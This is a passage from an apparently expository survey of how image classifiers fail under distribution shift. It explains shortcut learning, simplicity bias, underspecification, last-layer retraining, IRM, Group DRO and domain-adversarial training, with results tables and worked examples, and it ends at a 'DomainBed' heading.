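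Effective robustness can also make a bad model look good, because the accuracy a model has to beat is lower if it does poorly on ordinary pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore also compared each specially trained model with the same network after ordinary training, and called the difference in accuracy on the new set relative robustness. The two measures can disagree. One test used neighbouring video frames that look nearly identical to a person, and counted a model as wrong if it misclassified any of them. Networks trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the video frames than the ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

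### Corruptions and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues used this measure to check whether models that do well on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions also do well on new photographs. The table gives some of their results, with corruption accuracy averaged over the artificial corruptions they used.

| Model and training | ImageNet | Corruption accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
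| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, repainted and ordinary pictures | 76.7% | 44.0% | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, four of the corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram pictures | 85.4% | 65.5% | 1.3 |

DeepAugment and AugMix randomly distort the training images. Using both raised a network's accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points, but its accuracy on ImageNetV2 was about what one would expect from its ImageNet score. Across all the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and practically none with effective robustness on ObjectNet.

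These results suggest that a high average on ImageNet-C is not good evidence that a model will cope with change in general. ImageNetV2 is not a collection of foggy or noisy pictures, so there is little reason to expect training on foggy images to help there. ImageNet-C is still useful to developers whose cameras will operate in fog, because they need to know how a model performs in those conditions.

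Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were at most 2.1 points. Dataset size alone was not enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million extra images as EfficientNet-L2 had slightly negative effective robustness. Training on half of ImageNet's images, or even one in 32, lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

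The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, up to 29 points. But these collections may contain many pictures of paintings and toys, which would make ImageNet-R less of a change for those models than for the others. Taori and colleagues didn't know how many such pictures the Instagram collection contained.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how common these regular patterns are. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on pictures like its training data and on pictures from elsewhere. R² measures how well a line fits a set of points. It is 1 when all the points lie on the line and 0 when the line predicts no better than the average.

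| Training pictures | New pictures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps | New sites, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Camera traps | New sites, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures, lay on the same lines as modern networks. Training a model for longer or on more pictures of the same kind only moved it along its line.

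Existing theory gave no reason to expect this. Its guarantees have the form

|accuracy on old pictures − accuracy on new pictures| ≤ distance between the two distributions

If the distance is large, this allows almost any combination of accuracies, so two models with the same score on the old images could score very differently on the new ones. In these cases, their scores on the new images differed very little.

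When models' accuracies on the old and new test sets fall along a line, a benchmark is a good guide to which model will be most accurate in a new setting, but it doesn't reliably predict how accurate that model will be. A team that chose ResNet-152 over AlexNet from their ImageNet scores would have chosen correctly for ImageNetV2, even though both models lost more than 11 points. The team would still have to test the model on new pictures to find out whether 67% accuracy is good enough for its purpose.

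*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where networks' accuracies on the original and new test sets lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer tend to lie on a similar line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled pictures.

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, and difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose also that a classifier with skill *s* gets a picture right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Averaging over all the pictures gives

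accuracy = Φ( (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides (the probit transformation, which is very similar to the logit) gives (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in *s*. A second test set has different values of μ and σ, but the transformed accuracy is still linear in *s*, so plotting the two transformed accuracies against each other gives a straight line. A harder test set lowers every score but doesn't change the ranking, which depends only on *s*.

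The model depends on the assumption that a single number can describe a classifier's skill. This assumption fails if one network recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass around them, because the second may do better than the first on photos taken in meadows but worse on photos taken on beaches. Recht and colleagues presented the model only as a possible explanation.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

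Miller and colleagues found an exception in Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Networks must tell whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour, and they are tested on images from a new hospital that stains and scans its slides differently. Among networks that were right about 95% of the time at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so the original scores were no help in choosing between them. Averaging over ten training runs of each network didn't remove the variation, and neither did training first on ImageNet. Making large random changes to the training images reduced it.

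Noise can also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added random noise independently to each pixel of CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they used noise in which neighbouring pixels varied together, as they do in real pictures. This fits a mathematical model in which the line holds if the shift scales the variation in the data equally in all directions, and fails if it adds variation in directions that had little before.

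For camera traps, the line relating accuracy at familiar sites to accuracy at new sites was different for models first trained on ImageNet than for models trained only on camera-trap pictures. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows animals from more angles than a few fixed cameras do, which may help at a new site. For satellite images, which are all taken from above, ImageNet training raised accuracy but left the models on the same line as those trained without it.

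Sometimes the models that do best on familiar pictures do worst on new ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on several datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID means in-distribution and OOD means out-of-distribution). A shortcut feature can cause this pattern because it helps on familiar pictures, so a model that ignores it loses some accuracy on them. Xiao and colleagues' network trained on random backgrounds lost accuracy in this way.

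Teney and colleagues also point out that researchers often choose which models to study by their in-distribution accuracy. This excludes the models that would reveal a reversal, so reversals may be more common than published results suggest. It weakens the case for the line as a general rule, but not the evidence from the datasets where Miller and colleagues tested models of widely varying accuracy.

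Wrong labels are another possible cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that mislabelled training data can reverse the relationship when the data also contain nuisance features, which are details unrelated to the right answer. Roughly, a model can only fit a wrong label by using such details. This may do little harm on familiar data but can cause many errors when the details change. They prove that, under certain conditions, a simple linear classifier trained on such data must have a large error on new data. Medical imaging seems a likely place for this to happen, because chest X-ray labels extracted from written reports contain many errors and scanners add plenty of irrelevant detail to the images.

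### The test sets in 2025 and 2026

It is hard to say how close these test sets are to being solved, because comparable scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. ImageNet-A is probably among the closest, since accuracy on it rose quickly once networks had passed ResNet-50. CLIP later did well on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Web collections already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C, so researchers have built LAION-C, which uses less familiar distortions, to replace it.

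Labelling errors make high scores hard to interpret. ImageNet-C uses ImageNet's own validation images, so it has the same wrong labels. ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet use new pictures, but Volkov and colleagues found that they share ImageNet's labelling problems, and that ImageNetV2 has them at a similar rate to ImageNet. This contradicts Taori and colleagues, who assumed that human reviewers had left only correctly labelled pictures in these sets. Recht and colleagues did check ImageNetV2 by hand, but people without specialist knowledge can easily miss a label that confuses two similar snakes.

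If about 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, a model that always named the right object would score no more than about 88% on the original labels. EfficientNet-L2 had reached that level by 2020, and EVA-02 scores higher, presumably because it has learned some of the labellers' habits as well as the objects. If ImageNetV2 has a similar limit, EfficientNet-L2's score of 80.8% leaves room for about 7 points of real improvement, rather than the 19 points between its score and 100%.

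Near that limit, someone has to look at the pictures to decide whether the model or the label is wrong. Volkov and colleagues describe a case study on difficult ImageNet pictures for which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, disagreed with trained annotators. When the annotators looked again, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases.

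## 2019 to 2022: why networks rely on features that do not carry over

The new test sets measured how much accuracy networks lose on unfamiliar pictures, but did not show why a network learns to use grass when the cow itself is in the picture. Several groups studied this question with artificial tasks, where they could control exactly how well each cue predicted the label. They found more than one cause, some of which operate even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

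### When the shortcut is the better cue

In the simplest case, a network relies on a shortcut because no other rule gets more of the training pictures right. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal in 95% of the training pictures. The classifier reads the animal's shape correctly in only 85%, perhaps because many of the animals are small or half hidden. If the two cues go wrong independently of each other, 10,000 training pictures divide up like this:

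| | Shape right | Shape wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background right | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| Background wrong | 425 | 75 |

The cues conflict in 1,850 pictures, and the background is right in 1,425 (77%) of them, so the classifier does best by following the background when they conflict. In the remaining pictures, both cues give the same answer, so the classifier can always follow the background, which is right 95% of the time.

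Log-odds give the same result. A cue that is right with probability *p* has a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 2.94 for the background and 1.73 for the shape. When the cues agree, the classifier adds the weights and assigns a probability of 99% to the class they both indicate. When they conflict, it subtracts the smaller weight from the larger, which leaves 1.21 and a probability of 77% for the class indicated by the background.

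In a safari park where both animals stand on grass and sand equally often, the classifier's rule is right only half the time, while a rule based on shape alone would still be right 85% of the time. The classifier is also overconfident there. When the cues agree, it gives its answer a probability of 99% but is right only 85% of the time, and when they conflict, it gives a probability of 77% but is right only 15% of the time.

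The classifier has already learned the best rule for its training pictures, so more pictures from the same source would not help. Adding enough pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass would help, as would improving the classifier until it recognizes shapes correctly more than 95% of the time.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of failure structural. Their example is a skin cancer network that relied heavily on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have marked a lesion because of something the photograph doesn't show, so the ink adds information, and the most accurate network for those photographs has to use it. But a network meant to help doctors decide will be given photographs taken before anyone has drawn on the skin.

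This can't be the whole explanation. In most everyday photographs, the object itself contains enough information to identify it, but networks still use the background.

### Simplicity bias

Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly seen this as an advantage, because simple rules often work on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues looked at its disadvantages in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020).

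The researchers needed an exact definition of "simple", so they began with made-up data in which each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to classify every example.

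To find out which numbers a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them between examples, so that they no longer predicted the label. When the simple number was shuffled, the network did no better than guessing. Shuffling all 49 banded numbers had no effect on its answers and almost none on its confidence. The result was the same with 249 banded numbers and one simple one. The bands were not too hard to learn, since networks trained without the simple number classified every example correctly.

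Shah and colleagues then ran a similar test with images, placing a handwritten digit above a photograph and always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, classified the combined images by the digit alone, and replacing the vehicles at random did not affect their results. One of these networks could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them without the digits.

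In another experiment, the simple cue allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of the other cues (with seven bands) allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple cue and were right on about 95% of new examples. With the cows and camels, following the background gave the fewest errors, but here a more accurate rule was available. The networks did not learn it, even after the researchers tried many combinations of training settings.

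A possible reason is that memorisation left little error to train the networks to use the bands. They got 98% to 99.9% of the training examples right, which is more than the simple cue allows, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions.

Shah and colleagues also proved that simplicity bias occurs in a small network with one hidden layer, under certain conditions on its starting values and training. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later studied such networks more thoroughly and pointed out that the earlier experiments used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a "feature".

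Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the shortcuts in real photographs are the simpler cues. This is plausible for a green lawn compared with the outline of a cow, but nobody can count the cuts needed to separate cows from camels by shape. That is the main weakness of simplicity bias as an explanation for failures in real use. Simplicity bias may also do harm where there is no shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can do worse on one group of images just because that group is more complex for them, even when the training data are balanced.

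### Skewed training data

Both of these explanations assume that the core feature is either unreliable or complex. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which the core feature was simple and always predicted the correct label, while the shortcut did so only most of the time. Classifiers still used the shortcut, and the researchers traced this to two kinds of imbalance in the training data.

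They worked mainly with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. If such a classifier can get every training example right, long training moves it towards the solution with the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

The imbalance the researchers call geometric skew arises because separating many pictures takes larger weights than separating a few. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pictures have the usual background. A classifier that ignores the background needs shape weights large enough to separate all 1,000 pictures. A classifier that uses the background for the 950 needs shape weights only large enough to separate the other 50. The second solution has smaller weights overall, so training produces it. Experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 confirmed that larger collections require larger weights,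 and the researchers suspect this is because they contain more of the rare, difficult cases.

Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to separate the exceptions by the core feature, divided by the size needed to separate all the pictures. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight *w* satisfies

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If *r* is 0.01, *w* is at least 0.8. Changing the background of a picture then lowers its score by at least 1.6, so a picture that scored 1 in training drops to −0.6 or less and is misclassified. If *r* is close to 1, *w* has to be close to zero. As exceptions become rarer, *r* gets smaller and the classifier depends more on the shortcut.

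The other imbalance, statistical skew, affects training that stops after a limited time. At the start, every picture pushes the weights about equally hard. If the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures, 95 pictures push the background's weight up for every 5 that push it down, so it grows quickly. Later the classifier gets every picture right without needing the background, but its errors are then so small that training barely corrects the weights. After *t* steps, the background's remaining share shrinks roughly as 1/ln(*t*), so halving the share left after 1,000 steps takes a million steps in total.

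To separate this effect from the geometric one, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. For a second training set, they duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. This added no new images, so the geometry stayed the same. Neural networks trained on the second set lost more accuracy when the cue changed, on digits and CIFAR-10 alike.

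The researchers also tinted most pictures in a collection of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal, so the tint had no correlation with the label. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when they tinted all the test pictures green. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. A developer who only checked whether cats were bluer than dogs would have missed this correlation.

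The proofs apply only to linear classifiers on these easy tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues expect more kinds of failure in deep networks and real images, and they leave open whether one remedy could work for every kind.

### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so the training data alone does not determine which shortcut a network learns. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Since these models can't be told apart by their scores, which one training produces depends on arbitrary details such as the random numbers the network starts from.

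They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and *D* is 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak, the first has 30% of the population infected at once and the second has under 5%.

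Geirhos and colleagues had made a similar point in their paper on shortcut learning. According to D'Amour and colleagues, Geirhos's group observed that many rules can do well on a test set from the same source as the training data, but only some match what the developer intended. Geirhos's group also noted that incidental choices, such as the training algorithm, can make some rules easier to learn.

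D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices. The networks averaged 75.9% on ImageNet's validation images, with a spread of only 0.11 points. They also made 30 versions of a much larger network from the same pretrained model, which scored 86.2% with a spread of 0.09 points. They then gave both groups stress tests, which measure performance under specific changes that matter in practice. They report that a network's performance under distribution shift remained substantially uncertain even with its ImageNet score held fixed.

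A genetics experiment showed that a model's score on one population can be a poor guide to its score on another. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so a model can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from different choices among such variants. All did about equally well on new people from the mostly British population that supplied the training data, but their results varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both and 0 that the rankings were unrelated.

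They also analysed a simple type of network mathematically. For any such network, they could find a small shift in the data that tripled its error but hardly affected another network with the same test score. However, they chose that shift to harm the first network, and a new camera or a change in the weather would not target a particular network.

How much underspecification matters seems to depend on the shift. In Miller and colleagues' results, accuracy on ImageNetV2 closely tracks accuracy on ImageNet, so networks with equal ImageNet scores differ little on ImageNetV2. On the tissue images in Camelyon17, networks that did equally well at the hospitals used in training differed widely at a new one. In a case like that, a good result on an external test is evidence only about the particular network tested, and a network retrained with a new seed needs to be tested again.

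### Waterbirds and the last layer

A network that classifies an object by its background may have learned nothing about the object itself, or it may have learned about the object but given that information too little weight. Much of the research on this uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. A classifier has to decide whether each bird is a landbird or a waterbird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, which leaves 240 exceptions.

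Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on this dataset. They divide the test pictures into four groups by bird and background, and give the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained ResNet-50s on several versions of the Waterbirds dataset. They tested each network on the usual images and on images of the same kind of birds against a plain grey background.

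| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, land and water | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| All backgrounds plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On plain grey, the four networks did almost equally well. Even the network that had never seen an exception could recognise the birds once the misleading background was gone. The network in the last row had no chance to learn a link between bird and background from its training pictures, yet its worst-group accuracy was only 75.2% when real backgrounds appeared. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently lower worst-group accuracy even when a network uses no shortcut, so a low score doesn't prove that it uses one.

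Kirichenko and colleagues then corrected the networks by replacing only the last layer. A network's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to score the classes. They trained the new last layer on a small set of held-out pictures with equal numbers from all four groups. In these pictures the background doesn't predict the bird, so giving background features much weight wouldn't help the new layer classify the birds.

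Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, but that average uses the training set's mix of groups, in which the background usually matches the bird. The method also raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the pictures showed blond men.

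These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the core feature before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten zero or one in the top half and another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks relied only on the top digit and got every image in the worst group wrong. Their internal features still contained enough information to identify the bottom digits and the clothes, but much of that information was missing for the vehicles.

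When 1% of the training pictures had halves that did not match, the researchers could identify the bottom half from the network's features in all three cases, almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. Both groups' results can be right, because Shah and colleagues measured which cue determined a network's answers, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured what information its features contained. A network seems to lose the core feature only when that feature is much harder to learn and the training data contain almost no exceptions.

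Retraining the last layer was much less effective at reducing the reliance on texture that Geirhos and colleagues had measured. With a new last layer trained on the repainted pictures, a ResNet-50 chose shape over texture in 34.0% of its cue-conflict answers, up from 21.4%. Training the whole network on those pictures had given 81%. The new layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%. In this case, most of the gain from training the whole network must come from changes in the features.

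The method also requires someone to know what the shortcut is and to find enough pictures in which it fails. To correct a model that recognises a pneumothorax by the chest drain, a hospital would first have to notice that the model relies on drains, then find X-rays of patients with an untreated pneumothorax. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a later method by Qiu and colleagues that does not need a balanced set. It holds back some training pictures at random and retrains the last layer on them, giving more weight to those with a high loss. This can work only if the training data include pictures in which the shortcut fails.

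More recent methods try to correct a network without retraining it. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, break down a vision transformer's calculations into concepts that a person can recognise, then intervene on the ones behind a biased answer. They report that this beats existing methods by 11.0% on Waterbirds. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, locate the parts of each image that support the shortcut and the parts that support the intended task. Inside the network, they weaken the shortcut parts and strengthen the task parts. This generally narrowed the gaps between groups on Waterbirds and on medical images, but the method still needs labels for the suspected shortcut. Both results fit the idea that trained networks often contain more useful information than they use.

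### Cues people cannot see

Some of the cues that networks use are almost invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that deliberate attacks on networks work by altering "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They found that these patterns are widespread in standard datasets.

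This also explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out. The patterns predict the labels of new photographs, so different networks learn the same ones. They may also have some meaning to people. The same paper describes an experiment in which people could guess, well above chance, which label a computer had given to most of the altered images they saw.

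Non-robust features still work on new photographs that nobody has tampered with, but traces of how a picture was taken or stored may not, because cameras and software change. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether networks learn such traces as shortcuts. They focused on JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and often some colour information.

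The researchers defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training picture, using the setting of its class with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. The compression contained no information about the class at *p* = 0%, but narrowed the choice from 1,000 classes to about 45 at *p* = 100%. They trained a ResNet-50 for each value of *p*.

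As *p* increased, the networks' features revealed more about how a picture had been compressed. They also revealed more about whether it had been resized and which make of camera had taken it, although the researchers had linked neither to the classes. The networks seem to have become more sensitive to faint traces in general.

Only strong correlations noticeably reduced accuracy on the ordinary validation pictures. However, accuracy rose with *p* on test pictures compressed with the same setting for each class as the training pictures. A developer who tested only on such pictures would have seen the score improve while the network became worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs.

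Stojnić and colleagues also measured how much compression could affect a network's classifications. The network labelled each test picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled collection. In one version of the test, pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture, and all the others had a different one. The other version reversed this. If compression had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both versions, but the difference in accuracy grew as *p* increased. Two vision transformers showed the same pattern. The results support the claim that a stronger correlation makes a stronger shortcut, though they don't establish that the two are proportional.

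Similar correlations arise naturally. In a large web collection, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because sports photographers stand far from the players. The researchers took three sets of 6.4 million pictures from this collection, with weaker, normal and stronger links between topic and camera settings. Networks trained on the set with stronger links were more affected by the type of camera and worse at recognising objects.

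The effect of ordinary ImageNet training is smaller. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy and how many points it changed when compression, resizing or camera type favoured the right or the wrong answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Compression | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Extra colour changes and blur | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Correction layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
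| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The correction layer goes on top of a finished network. Stojnić and colleagues trained it to change the features as little as possible while preventing a second classifier from identifying the compression setting. The layer also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type, but it lowered accuracy by one point.

A few points is a small difference on ImageNet, where compression and class are naturally only weakly linked. The link may be far stronger when the classes come from different sources, as in the early COVID-19 collections.

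Reducing this sensitivity also improved accuracy on some of the shifted test sets. Training with the extra colour changes and blur raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on a set of sketches. Some of this gain may be unrelated to cameras or compression, since training on greyscale pictures better prepares a network for sketches. The correction layer is a better test because it is trained only to hide compression. It improved many of the models that Stojnić and colleagues tried, especially those most sensitive to these traces, but it sometimes made less sensitive ones such as DINOv2 worse.

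## 2019 to 2022: training methods meant to withstand a shift

Retraining the last layer corrects a network after someone has found the shortcut. Other researchers tried to change training so that the network would not learn to rely on the shortcut. Most of their methods use the fact that training images often come from several sources, such as different cameras or hospitals, which papers call environments or domains. Standard training shuffles all the images together. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling destroys useful information, because a cue whose link to the label varies between environments is probably a shortcut.

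### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to use features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits labelled as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They switched a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour predicts the label correctly in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

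As in the cows and camels example, the ideal classifier weights each cue by its log-odds. For shape, the weight is 1.10 in both training environments. For colour, it is 1.39 in one and 2.20 in the other, so no single weight is best in both. A classifier can be optimal in both environments only if its features exclude colour.

Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an image into features, *w* the classifier that uses them, and R_e the average loss in environment *e*. The objective is

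minimise over Φ and *w*: Σ_e R_e(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* must also minimise R_e(*w* ∘ Φ) in each environment *e* separately

This is hard to solve directly because each environment adds a second minimisation inside the first. In the practical version, Φ produces the final score itself, and *w* is just a number that multiplies the score:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(*w* · Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

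The slope is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose a classifier uses only colour and always assigns its answer a probability of 85%. That probability is too low in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and too high in the other, so the slopes are about −0.09 and +0.09. A classifier that uses only shape and always assigns its answer a probability of 75% has a slope of zero in both. But its total loss is higher (1.12, compared with 0.85), so it scores better on the objective than the colour classifier only if λ is above about 19. Choosing λ later turned out to be a serious difficulty.

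| Training on Colored MNIST | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came fairly close to the 75% that is possible without colour. Removing the colour worked better, but someone has to know that colour is the shortcut. IRM needs only a record of which environment each image came from, as long as the shortcut's strength varies between them. If colour had predicted the label correctly 80% of the time in both environments, nothing would have led IRM to discard it. Chest drains may be a similarly consistent shortcut, since hospitals everywhere use them.

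### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that the developer already suspects a particular shortcut. They divide the training images into groups by label and shortcut. For hair colour in the CelebA photographs, the groups are blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women. Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) then minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

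minimise over θ: max over groups *g* of (average loss on group *g*)

Here θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. The procedure gives each group a weight. During training, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the network, counting each image in proportion to its group's weight.

With ordinary training settings, Group DRO did not help on CelebA. Both the standard network and the Group DRO network learned to classify almost every training image correctly, so the loss was close to zero in every group and reweighting the groups had little effect. On test images, both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The researchers therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more heavily than usual or by ending training early. With the heavy penalty, worst-group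 accuracy was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for standard training.

Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test images. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the size of the group and C is a constant they tuned, so that training would give the small groups more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by another percentage point.

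After tuning all the methods, they compared Group DRO with a simpler remedy, which is to draw training images from every group equally often.

| CelebA, hair colour | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Most of the gain came from equal sampling. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that simple balancing is competitive when group labels exist. On a language task in the same experiments, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than standard training, while Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points.

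These large improvements are the strongest argument for a purpose-built method. But the method requires a group label for every training image, such as whether each patient with a pneumothorax had a drain. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that such labels are often unavailable, ambiguous or expensive.

A network that uses a shortcut should have trouble with the exceptions, which could make it possible to find them automatically. Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked training images by how often a network learned them and later got them wrong again. On Waterbirds, this ranking picked out the birds on the wrong background with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking. On MetaShift, another collection with misleading backgrounds, it was barely better than random (35.9% against 30.4%). Training on subsets of images with a weaker shortcut also did not reliably produce more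 robust networks.

### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, tries to remove whatever reveals the source of an image. It adds a second classifier, *d*, which receives the network's features and has to name the source. Training then pulls in two directions:

minimise over Φ and *w*, maximise over *d*: (label loss of *w* ∘ Φ) − λ · (source loss of *d* ∘ Φ)

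The second classifier learns to identify the source hospital, while the features change to make that harder and still predict the right label. If this succeeds, the features look the same for every hospital, so the label classifier cannot use the hospital as a cue.

However, real signs of disease can also indicate where an image came from. In Zech and colleagues' data, pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Features that detect pneumonia perfectly would therefore help to identify the hospital, and removing all information about the hospital would damage those features. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. A variant that matches the features separately within each class avoids part of the problem, but it can still fail if the cases within a class differ, for example if pneumonia is more severe at one hospital than another.

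The method requires a record of where each training image came from. In its original form, it also uses unlabelled images from the new setting. A hospital can supply these once it has decided to install a system, but a developer who plans to sell to hundreds of hospitals does not have them in advance.

### DomainBed

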